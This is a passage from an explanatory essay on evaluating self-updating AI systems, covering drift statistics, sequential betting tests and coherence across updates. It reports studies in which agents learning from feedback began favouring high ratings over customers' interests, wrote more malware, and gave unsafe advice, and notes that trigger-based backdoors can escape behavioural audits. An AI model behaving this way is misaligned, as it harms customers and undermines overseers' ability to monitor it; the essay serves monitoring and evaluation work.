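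It is worth asking about a model's preferences through both forced choices and open or direct questions, because the answers can differ. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's many forced choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked directly. They also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. In a little over 60% of cases, the largest models named the option that ranked highest in their forced choices. That is probably far better than guessing among many paintings, but a ranking from forced choices still often fails to predict the same model's free answers.

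### Why one total score hides trade-offs

A buyer would like a single number for how incoherent a system is. Philosophers have faced a similar problem, because the probability axioms only divide sets of beliefs into coherent and incoherent, and almost everyone's are incoherent. A person who obeyed the axioms fully would be certain of every logical truth. As *Settling the Unsettled* points out, most people give an unproven mathematical theorem a probability of about 0.5, and it seems harsh to call that irrational. Julia Staffel examined how to measure degrees of incoherence in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015), and argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2018) that less incoherent beliefs are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

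Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, describes Staffel's result as showing that for any incoherent beliefs, some change towards coherence is certain to make them more accurate and reduce the losses a bettor could force. He does not read her argument as covering every change that makes beliefs more coherent, and he thinks it needs a small correction.

A system might assign probability 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The total squared error is then 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 if the claim is true and 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 if it is false. Changing the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the error slightly in both cases, to 0.605 and 0.405. Changing them to 0.4 and 0.6 also removes the contradiction, but it raises the error to 0.72 if the claim is true. Both changes reduce the incoherence score to zero, so an evaluator cannot tell from that score which one risked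 increasing the error.

Staffel considers a single set of probabilities. A score for an AI system would also have to combine scatter, cycles and unequal treatment, which have no common unit. Paleka and colleagues can add up their arbitrage scores because each is a profit in the same imaginary market. Suppose the shop is choosing between two hypothetical assistants. One fails 30% of like-case pairs, and its repeated replies disagree 2% of the time. The other fails 2% of like-case pairs, and its repeated replies disagree 30% of the time. Both average 16%. The first consistently disadvantages people who write in a certain way, while the second gives everyone much the same odds and leaves the result to chance. The average doesn't distinguish them, though the first may cause the shop a legal problem and the second a stream of complaints.

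## Comparing versions and following them through many updates

Suppose the shop's refund assistant learns from a month of customer ratings, and the shop wants to know how far it has changed. The evaluator has frozen copies of the reference and current versions, and one set of test items for both. The evaluator could give every item to both versions and count the items on which their answers differ. That count is easy to explain to a shop owner, but it can fall when drift rises.

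### Why counting changed answers misleads

Replies sampled from two versions of an assistant can differ less often when its behavior has drifted than when it hasn't. If the reference version and the current version both grant a late request with probability 0.7, there has been no drift. One reply from each version will still differ, with one granting the request and the other refusing it, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the current version instead grants the request with probability 0.9, an increase of 20 percentage points, the replies differ with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

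Scatter causes the problem, so the evaluator has to measure it and subtract it. Two replies from the reference version disagree 42% of the time and two replies from the current version 18% of the time, for an average of 30%. The excess disagreement is 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 shift. For any grant probabilities p and q,

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] = (p − q)²

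so the excess is zero only when the two versions have the same disposition. If an item has more than two possible replies, the excess is half the sum of the squared shifts in their probabilities.

The evaluator should estimate each version's disagreement with itself from pairs of separate replies. Squaring the difference between the two observed grant rates would suggest drift even when there is none. With 30 replies from each version and a true grant rate of 0.7 in both, that square averages 0.014, the same as for a real shift of about 12 points. The evaluator should also calculate the excess for each item before averaging, because opposite shifts cancel out in an overall grant rate, as they do with like-case pairs.

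The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the same subtraction. It compares two sets of outputs by their maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more similar the texts are within each set than between the sets. If only identical replies count as similar, the square of this quantity is twice the excess disagreement. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test's median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) was 77.4% against a range of alterations. The paper then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave outputs with a different distribution from those of Meta's released weights.

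Outputs can also differ for reasons other than learning. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that copies of the same model could look far apart on this kind of test because providers ran them on different software. The test also usually missed a switch to smaller models that stored their weights less precisely. An evaluator should therefore run both versions on the same software with the same settings, and compare the reference version with a second copy of itself to see how much the outputs differ because of the setup alone.

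People who can access a model only through a company's public service can still watch for unannounced changes. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of text collected at different times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) records the probabilities that a service reports for a single output token, which is cheap enough to do every hour. Over more than four months, this method flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services. Nobody outside the companies knew the true number of changes, so the researchers set a strict threshold of at least 12 standard deviations above each service's recent average.

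These methods mostly check whether a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), for example, tests the hypothesis that the model's parameters are the same at two times. We already know that hypothesis is false for a system designed to update its weights every few hours. Such a test can reveal an update that the developer did not announce, but the evaluator of a learning system mainly needs to know which dispositions changed and by how much.

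### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In the best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) counted the answers that changed between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had released these versions as periodic updates, so the study does not cover systems that learn by themselves.

One task was to count the "happy" numbers in an interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed, and its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. For GPT-3.5, 77.2% of final answers changed, but accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%.

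Chen and colleagues used a low temperature to reduce scatter but did not subtract the scatter that remained. At least 48.4% of GPT-4's answers must have changed to produce its fall in accuracy, so scatter cannot explain most of its mismatch. For GPT-3.5, the change in accuracy needs only 17.6% of answers to have changed. GPT-3.5's other changed answers could be drift from one wrong number to another, or the normal variation of a model that often guesses.

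Chen and colleagues' most noticed result, reported in the July 2023 version of their study, was that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The essay also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this account, GPT-4's default guess had changed, and neither version was really checking for divisors.

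More broadly, the essay criticised people for confusing behaviour with capability. A model may have an ability that it does not show in response to a particular prompt, and companies' regular fine-tuning can change whether it shows that ability without removing it. The code results had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues counted code as a failure if it would not run exactly as the model gave it, and the June version of GPT-4 had begun to put extra text around its code.

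Chen and colleagues later revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version called almost every number composite. A model could reach the March score with very little ability to identify primes. About two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so a model that called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on an equal mixture of primes and composites. The essay's test excluded composites with small factors, which explains how it could find almost no ability in the March version.

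The revised study also gives a likely reason for much of the change. Its prompt asked the models to reason step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 stopped doing so, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June.

The criticism refutes the claim that GPT-4 had lost an ability, but the essay accepts that the model's behaviour had drifted and that such changes can break products built on a model. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model has lost an ability should try several prompts designed to bring it out. To measure drift in dispositions, the evaluator should use the prompts that customers use.

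### How many samples a comparison needs

The required sample grows quickly as the shift gets smaller. A standard approximation for comparing two rates is

samples per version ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. To tell 0.7 from 0.8, the evaluator needs 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 replies from each version.

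| Shift in probability | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 59 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 290 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 1,250 |
| 0.70 to 0.705 | 131,000 |
| 0.99 to 0.98 | 2,300 |

The last row matters for safety because a refusal rate that falls from 99% to 98% doubles the number of harmful replies. An evaluator who needs only the average rate over many late requests can spread the replies over different requests. To show that one particular request has drifted, the evaluator needs the full number of replies for that request.

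If the reference version is measured very precisely once, before release, detecting a shift from 0.7 to 0.8 takes only about 150 replies from each new version. At one update every five hours, the fastest pace reported for Cursor's coding model, that is still about 5,000 replies a week for a single item.

### Checking again and again without false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if the evaluator runs it once. After 14 independent tests of a system that has not drifted, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. If the system updates every five hours and the evaluator tests each update, the chance reaches 51% in about three days and about 82% in a week. The evaluator could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% among all the planned tests, but the number of tests is unknown when a system keeps learning with no planned last update.

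Testing by betting solves this problem. The evaluator starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the assistant still grants a certain request with probability 0.7. Suppose the evaluator suspects the rate has risen to 0.9. After each grant the money is multiplied by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and after each refusal by 0.1/0.3, or one-third. If the rate is still 0.7, the average multiplier is

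0.7 × (0.9/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.1/0.3) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

so the bet is fair and the evaluator has no way to make money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches £20 to 1 in 20. An alarm at £20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole period of monitoring, even if the evaluator looks at the total after every reply.

If the true rate is 0.9, the natural logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.116, per reply. Reaching £20 requires growth of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm takes about 26 replies. A run of 12 grants would be enough to trigger it.

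The evaluator must choose the bet carefully, because a bet on 0.9 loses money in the long run if the true rate is 0.8, and may never raise an alarm. A bet on 0.8 would detect a shift to 0.8 in about 116 replies and a shift to 0.9 in about 38. To detect a fall as well, the evaluator can put half of the £1 on a higher rate and half on a lower one.

The money can carry over from one version to the next, so one 5% limit covers the entire series of updates. But the money shrinks while the rate stays the same. After 200 replies at the old rate, a bet on 0.8 would typically be down to less than a penny, and detecting the shift would then take about 335 replies instead of 116. Holding back part of the original £1 for new bets later limits this delay without raising the false-alarm rate.

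Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply the method to cases where the evaluator knows neither the old rate nor the likely direction of drift. They send each prompt to both the reference model and the current one, and score the replies for some behaviour, such as toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair of replies multiplies the money by

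(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b is the reference model's score and b′ the current model's. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier replies which scores tell the models apart, so it improves the bet as the test goes on. The number ε is a tolerance. If the two models differ by no more than ε, as the test measures distance, the top line averages at most 1 + ε. Since that is never more than e^ε, the bet cannot make money on average.

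To test the method, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints most like the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They also showed how to choose the tolerance, ε. In one experiment, they set it to the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, so that a change no larger than an ordinary settings change would not count. The test then picked out five versions they had trained on supposedly unrelated tasks. One of these, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

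Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when it sees a certain trigger. If the prompts never include the trigger, the test will not detect the backdoor, however many rounds of betting it runs. The test also depends on a scoring function, and nobody has a reliable one for behaviours such as deception.

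### Drift too slow to see in one step

Comparing each version with the one before shows what the latest update did, but it can miss gradual change. Suppose the refund assistant's grant rate on late requests rises by half a percentage point at every update. Detecting one such rise takes about 131,000 replies from each version, so a routine comparison will almost always miss it. After forty updates, or just over eight days at five hours per update, the rate will have risen by 20 points. Comparing the current version with the reference version can detect that rise with about 60 replies from each.

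Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful for finding a sudden jump and the update that caused it. It can also catch a reversal, where one update makes the assistant more generous and the next makes it strict again. The latest version then matches the reference, although the assistant treated customers differently in between. When the shop changes its policy, the evaluator needs a new reference for the affected items and should keep the old one for the rest.

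### Agents that became less safe as they learned

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) followed systems as they learned. They use "misevolution" for cases in which learning from experience changes an agent in unintended, harmful ways, without anyone attacking it or choosing bad training data.

In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, two Qwen models, each with 7 billion weights, invented coding problems, solved them and trained on the results for 200 steps. A program checked the solutions. Every ten steps, the researchers gave each model the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench test set and counted the safe replies. Safety declined gradually in both models, although none of the coding problems was about harmful requests. A comparison of successive checkpoints might miss this kind of side effect. The models always gave their most probable next word, which removed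 random variation from the test but also hid any change in probability too small to alter that word.

A second experiment did not change the model's weights. A coding agent built on a much larger Qwen model worked through 50 software problems three times and saved the strategies that had succeeded as memories. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write malicious code, using 160 requests from eight categories of malware. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the memories and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

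Chance cannot explain a fall of 45 points on 160 requests, but the memories may not be the only cause. Before the learning, the agent's instructions only described it as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, they also encouraged it to use strategies from earlier successful tasks to complete the current one. That encouragement might weaken refusals regardless of what the memories contain. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the memories, the researchers would need to test the agent on the new instructions with an empty memory, and again with irrelevant text as long as the memories.

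The third experiment closely resembles the invented refund assistant. One copy of a Qwen model with 72 billion weights played a customer service agent and another played its customers, for 100 rounds. The agent stored the rating and comments it received in each round and could consult them later. Shao and colleagues gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. According to their logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

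The story is plausible, but ten queries are too few to show how sudden the change was. If an agent mishandled a quarter of such queries, it would still handle all ten correctly about 6% of the time. It is also unclear where the ratings came from, because the rating instructions in the paper's appendix are for a different scenario, in which a customer gives high marks only to a salesperson who lies about a drone.

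In a more controlled version of the experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a handwritten memory of three successes and three failures. They tested 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, top models with the memories chose what had earned good ratings over what served the customer or the business. In one medical case, Gemini suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The researchers observed no unsafe replies from any model when it was tested without the memories.

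Learning can also change how the parts of an agent fit together. Another system in the study spent 20 rounds rearranging its own workflow to get better at programming, and the share of malware requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The workflow it settled on, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and chose one of them. When the request was malicious, it tended to choose the most detailed attempt.

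The remedies helped only partly:

| What had learned | Remedy | Measure | After learning | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through self-training | More safety training afterwards | Safe replies | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory of coding strategies | An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules | Refusals | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of customer ratings and similar feedback | The same kind of instruction | Unsafe replies | 71.8% | 51.4% |
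| Workflow | An instruction to consider safety when choosing an attempt | Refusals | 5.6% | 13.1% |

### Incoherence or only drift?

Shao and colleagues measured changes in average rates, which are drift. An agent that refunds everyone after round 60 may be consistently following a single bad rule. The coding agent that refused 54.4% of malicious requests could be refusing each one about half the time, or always refusing some kinds and never others. The second pattern might be a contradiction, but only if the requests it treated differently were alike in every relevant respect, and the test set did not consist of matched pairs.

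The invented assistant shows how much an average can hide. Suppose the reference version refuses 95% of late requests, whether the customer writes formally or casually, and two later versions each refuse 50% overall.

| Version | Refusals, formal | Refusals, casual | Overall refusals | Average excess disagreement with the reference | Gap between formal and casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
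| Later version A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Later version B | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.41 | 90 points |

A study that reported only overall refusals would show the same drift in A and B. Excess disagreement is larger for B because the entire change falls on casual requests, but it does not show that those requests were equivalent to the others. To find the contradiction in B, the evaluator has to run the linked items from the single-version tests on each saved version and plot those scores alongside the drift.

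The controlled memory experiment comes closer to showing incoherence. The same weights gave safe replies without the memories and often unsafe ones with them, which suggests that the memories and the weights favoured incompatible answers to the same query. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the experiment does not establish how often real products contain similar ones.

### Copies that learn separately

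If each branch of the shop has its own assistant, the evaluator follows many series of versions at once. The copies can diverge even when they serve identical customers.

Suppose each copy starts with two memories of late requests, one that it granted and one that it refused. For every new request, it recalls one memory at random, makes the same decision and stores that decision as a new memory. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The first few decisions have a lasting influence because each one makes the same decision more likely next time. In the long run, each copy settles at its own grant rate, and every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. About one copy in five ends up granting fewer than 10% or more than 90% of late requests. The average grant rate across all the copies stays at 50%, so a monitor that pools their decisions would detect no drift.

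The evaluator should therefore report the spread among copies as well as their average. Some of the observed spread comes from sampling. If the shop has many copies that all grant 70% of requests, and the evaluator collects 30 replies from each, the observed rates will have a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. If the observed standard deviation is instead 15 points, the real spread is √(15² − 8.4²), or about 12 points. The average excess disagreement between pairs of copies is twice the square of the real spread, here about 0.03.

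An average spread is a poor way to detect rare bad copies. Finding a fault that affects one copy in 100 takes about 300 copies, just as finding a 1-in-100 reply takes about 300 repeats. The evaluator also has to use items that expose the fault. Personal learning is meant to create some differences between copies, so this test should use items whose answers ought not to depend on the user.

### Simulating what a system might become

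Testing copies after release finds problems that customers may already have encountered. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running a system through simulated futures before release, in what they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox. An evaluator runs many copies through long series of sessions and lets them learn. At regular intervals, the evaluator pauses each copy's learning, tests its capabilities and propensities, and then lets it continue.

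The experiences can come from a script, which lets the evaluator repeat a condition exactly or plan an attack, or from simulated users who react to the system as real customers would. A more independent system could choose its own next task. For the refund assistant, the evaluator might run 200 copies through a simulated year, half with only honest customers and half with some who exaggerate faults, and count how many copies stop following the return policy.

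These runs help map which kinds of behaviour the system can reach and how likely each one is under ordinary use. They also provide training data for a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts how the system will behave after some upcoming experiences, given its present state. A useful monitor would include uncertainty in its forecasts and raise a warning when a copy became hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one example of such forecasting, which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a single conversation. Their paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiments on stored memories or changing weights.

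They identify two obstacles that could defeat the plan. One is chaos, in which tiny differences between two copies grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose an evaluator knows a copy's grant rate to within 0.1 percentage points, and the forecast error doubles at each update. After eight updates, the error exceeds 20 points. Measuring the starting rate ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about three updates.

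The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. The assistant might, for example, recall three past decisions at random and follow the majority. If 60% of its memories are grants, it grants the next request with probability 0.648, so the share of grants tends to rise; if 40% are grants, the probability is 0.352 and the share tends to fall. Copies that start well above half will usually end up granting nearly everything, and those that start well below half will usually end up refusing nearly everything. An evaluator who started every simulated copy at 80% grants would probably never see the second outcome.

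Both obstacles are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One pair of similar copies that rapidly diverge can show sensitivity to small differences, and one run that ends somewhere new can reveal another attractor. But no finite number of well-behaved runs proves that other runs would behave well, and attackers can search for inputs the evaluator did not try. Pacchiardi and colleagues respond that nobody yet knows how common either problem is in real systems, and that the way to find out is to run such simulations on today's products. They also suggest building systems whose updates shrink small differences, or that pause learning when forecasts become unreliable.

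Simulation results also depend on how the customers are simulated. In the service experiment by Shao and colleagues, the same model generated both sides of the conversation, and this setup may reward habits that real people would dislike. The evaluator can check the simulation by comparing its paths with those of copies already in use. If the real copies regularly fall outside the simulated range, the simulation is missing something that affects how they change.

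### Test items that lose their value

A fixed set of items makes versions comparable, but the items become less informative once a developer uses them to decide which updates to keep. Shao and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers test each change a system makes to itself against a safety-critical test suite before the change goes live, but using the suite this way makes its scores less informative too.

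Suppose a developer has ten candidate updates for the refund assistant, and each would handle 80% of customers' requests correctly. On a 100-item test, chance gives each score a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If those chance differences are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 86%. The developer releases that candidate and reports 86%, although it will handle only 80% of customers' requests correctly. If the developer selects this way at every update, the reported score can stay above the true one indefinitely.

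Selecting updates by their test scores also favours faults that the test items do not cover. If a test catches 90% of harmful updates, and ten harmful ones reach it over a few months, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An update that makes the assistant unfair to people who write in Polish will easily pass if every item is in English. After many rounds, the system can score perfectly on the old items while faults accumulate elsewhere, even if it never trains on those items.

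To measure the effect, the evaluator can keep a reserve of items that play no part in choosing updates. If the reference version scored the same on the regular items and the reserve, but the current version scores 95% on the regular items and 82% on the reserve, the 13-point gap suggests that using the regular items to choose updates has inflated the scores on them. The same thing happens to the reserve if developers reject updates because of its results, so it needs replacing from time to time. The new items may be harder than the old ones, so the evaluator can also test the frozen copy of the reference version on them and compare both versions on the same questions.

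## Testing whether a system updates as its own predictions say it will

Comparing versions of a system shows how much it has changed, but not whether it had good reason to change. An evaluator can check this by testing the update procedure for updating incoherence. The test compares the system's current prediction with the predictions that copies of it make after learning from feedback the system expects to receive.

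Suppose the invented refund assistant assigns a probability of 0.30 to the claim that the next late customer has a faulty product. Tonight it will learn from a batch of ratings, and it assigns equal probability to two kinds of batch. One would raise its probability for the claim to 0.55, and the other would lower it to 0.25. The average of these is 0.40, ten percentage points above its current 0.30.

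These probabilities are inconsistent. Over 1,000 nights like this one, the first kind of batch would arrive on 500. If 0.55 is the right probability after that batch, the next late customer would have a faulty product on 275 of those nights. The second kind would arrive on the other 500, and at 0.25 the customer would have a faulty product on 125 of them. That makes 400 nights in 1,000, so anyone who accepts the later probabilities should already be at 0.40. An agent that starts with consistent probabilities and conditions on whatever it learns, as in standard Bayesian updating, never has a gap between its current probability and the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later.

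A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value, as with the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. The predictions of a system without updating incoherence are a martingale.

### Reflection and the Dutch book across time

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement, which he called Reflection. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* states it as

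P( H | P_new(H) = r ) = r

where P is the agent's present probability and P_new its later one. On the supposition that you will later give H a probability of r, you should give it r now. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating one's future selves as experts.

Averaging Reflection over all possible values of r gives the martingale property, but the martingale property does not guarantee Reflection. Suppose the assistant's probability is 0.40 and a coin toss will move it to 0.55 or 0.25. Those values average to 0.40, so the martingale property holds. But if the assistant knows that the coin has nothing to do with faulty products, its present probability conditional on ending up at 0.55 is still 0.40, whereas Reflection requires 0.55. A test that checks only averages will therefore miss an update that is pure noise, provided the noise averages to zero.

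The best-known argument for these requirements is a Dutch book whose bets take place at different times. David Lewis devised one to defend conditioning, and van Fraassen used another to defend Reflection. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with three trades. In the assistant's case, the trades can involve a ticket that pays £1 if the next late customer's product is not faulty. The assistant values this ticket at 70p now and will value it at 45p or 75p after the update, for an average of 60p.

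1. Before the update, a bettor sells the assistant the ticket for 70p.
2. The bettor also pays the assistant 60p for a promise to hand over, after the update, whatever the ticket is then worth to it.
3. After the update, the assistant hands over that sum, and the bettor uses it to buy the ticket back.

The assistant considers every trade fair, yet it ends up 10p poorer whichever ratings arrive and whatever the state of the product.

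Reason and colleagues also calculate the largest loss that a bettor can guarantee if the assistant must always be able to cover the contracts it has sold. The answer depends on the total variation, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to any event. The maximum sure loss, as a share of the assistant's initial wealth, is

TV / (1 + TV)

Here TV is 0.10, so the loss is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%. An assistant that starts with £1.10 has £1.00 left after the first two trades, just enough to cover a £1 ticket. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of bets can guarantee a larger loss.

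### Agents that expect to forget or to be drugged

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* says that most philosophers find Reflection implausible because of convincing counterexamples. William Talbott described one in 1991. A person who ate spaghetti tonight is certain of it, but knows that in a year they will have forgotten and will go by how often they usually eat spaghetti. They expect their later probability to be well below 1, but it would be silly to become less certain now. David Christensen's example from the same year is a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it should not start believing now that they will be able to fly. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, points out that Reflection requires people to be sure now that if they later became sure they could drive safely after ten drinks, they would be right.

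Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of these cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. He responded with a more general version of the principle. Briggs explains that the counterexamples also undermine the argument for conditioning, which relies on the same kind of Dutch book. Briggs proposed a test to separate the Dutch books that reveal a real fault from those that do not. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects this test, arguing that it sets the standard of coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Christensen had noted that a bettor can also guarantee a profit from a married couple who disagree about the odds, although neither of them is irrational.

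An assistant learning from ratings that reward generosity is like the person who expects to take the drug. Raising its present figure from 0.30 to 0.40 would close the gap, but it would introduce the error a night early. An evaluator who finds a gap should therefore work out whether the present figure or the expected later one is wrong before anyone tries to close the gap.

The way the copies move gives some clues about the cause. The drug in Christensen's example changes people's beliefs in the same way whatever evidence they see. Similarly, if every copy of the assistant moves up by about ten points whatever its ratings, the update is probably not responding to evidence. Forgetting also tends to leave a recognisable pattern. Suppose the assistant gives 0.99 to the claim that the shop closes on Sundays, and copies average 0.80 after learning from batches that never mention opening hours.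 The 19-point gap is then probably due to forgetting, and the evaluator has found it before it affects any customer.

The philosophical dispute is largely about whether the person in these examples is irrational. The shop's problem is simpler, because it is buying a model and an update rule together. If the update rule affects the model as the drug affects the person, the product is faulty even if nothing is wrong with the model's present predictions.

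### Measuring the gap with updated copies

Reason and colleagues turned the principle into a test for any system that can make predictions and update itself. The evaluator chooses a target, which is something the system predicts, and records its current prediction. The rest of the test repeats the same round many times:

1. Draw a batch of imagined data from the system's own predictions.
2. Update a fresh copy of the system on that batch.
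3. Record the copy's prediction for the target, then discard the copy.

The average of the copies' predictions estimates what the system should expect to predict after the update. The data must be generated from the system's own predictions, because with real data a system that is coherent but inaccurate could also fail the test. The evaluator runs the actual update, so the system doesn't need to have beliefs about how its training works. It can therefore fail because the update changes its predictions in ways it didn't anticipate, as a person could if they were drugged without knowing it.

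The size of the gap alone is hard to compare between systems, because some systems move much more than others at each update. Reason and colleagues therefore divide the squared gap by the variance of the copies' predictions around their own average. They call the result the incoherence ratio, Ψ. In the invented example, the two possible predictions are each 0.15 from their average of 0.40, so

Ψ = 0.10² / 0.15² = 0.01 / 0.0225 = 0.44

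The predictable shift accounts for 31% of the average squared movement. This is the systematic share, Ψ/(1 + Ψ). The other 69% depends on which batch arrives. If every batch produced the same ten-point rise, the variance would be zero and Ψ would be infinite. Ψ would be zero if the current prediction matched the average prediction after an update.

For a target with several possible outcomes, the evaluator measures the distance between whole lists of probabilities. Chance makes the squared gap look too large, on average by the variance divided by the number of copies. The evaluator subtracts this excess, which for 20 copies in this example is 0.0225/20, or about 0.001. The corrected estimate for a coherent system will sometimes be slightly negative.

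Reason and colleagues test whether a system is exactly coherent by betting, as in the tests for drift, with the alarm again at £20. Each bet is that the next copy will move in the direction that earlier copies moved on average. The method scales its bets by the largest movement theoretically possible, which keeps false alarms within their limit but makes the test slow when updates are small. Under these rules, the invented example would need about 90 copies to raise the alarm, even if every bet were the maximum size from the start.

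### Coherence and accuracy in small models

Reason and colleagues first tried the method on Gaussian processes, which estimate a curve and their own uncertainty about it from observed points. An exact Gaussian process updates by conditioning, so it is coherent. A sparse one saves computation by summarising the data with a smaller set of points. The researchers gave each model 24 observations, then a batch of 8 more. Some sparse models kept their original summary points during the update, while others chose new ones. Another model, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), learned by adding data to its context.

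In the table, error is the distance from the exact model's predictions after the update, so zero is perfect. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the betting test detected incoherence within 1,000 rounds.

| Model | Summary points | Ψ | Error after update | Incoherence detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Sparse, points kept | 10 | 0.124 | 0.66 | 99% |
| Sparse, points chosen again | 10 | 1.16 | 0.66 | 100% |
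| Sparse, points kept | 14 | 0.066 | 0.17 | 95% |
| Sparse, points chosen again | 14 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 99% |
| Sparse, points kept | 20 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 46% |
| Sparse, points chosen again | 20 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 | 29% |
| Transformer | None | 0.013 | 0.0029 | 99% |

For a given number of points, the two kinds of sparse model make identical predictions before the update, so no test of a single version could tell them apart. With 14 points, the model that chose its points again was about seven times as incoherent as the one that kept them, but slightly more accurate after the update. Choosing points to cover the new data meant losing some coverage of the old. Ψ does not determine how easy incoherence is to detect. The transformer in the last row had a Ψ close to that of the sparse model that kept 20 points, but the test detected its incoherence about twice as often, because detection depends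 mainly on the absolute size of the gap.

The researchers then tested a wider range of models on eight public datasets about subjects such as concrete strength, house prices and heart disease. One or the other of two variants of TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, made the most accurate predictions on seven of the eight. Yet on all five classification datasets, Ψ for both variants was at least about ten times as high as for a standard Bayesian approximation that was generally less accurate. The median Ψ was only 0.007 for ordinary logistic regression, which is not designed to be Bayesian, but 0.71 for BART, which its designers built on Bayesian principles.

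Most of BART's incoherence came from randomness in its fitting procedure. The researchers checked this on three datasets by rerunning the procedure on the old data with new random seeds. On each dataset, the squared gap was 1.1 to 1.2 times as large as after a real update. The current version was itself a chance result, and almost any rerun would have moved away from it. Tests of language models should include the same control.

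Incoherence can also affect decisions. Suppose the shop's staff can inspect one batch of returned products, and the assistant chooses the batch that should reduce its uncertainty most. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.611 at the assistant's current probability of 0.30 and averages 0.625 at the two later ones, so inspecting the batch would leave the assistant slightly less certain. But the entropy at 0.40, the average later prediction, is 0.673, and compared with that figure, inspecting the batch reduces uncertainty by 0.048. The two calculations always agree for a coherent system, but here they disagree about whether the batch is worth inspecting.

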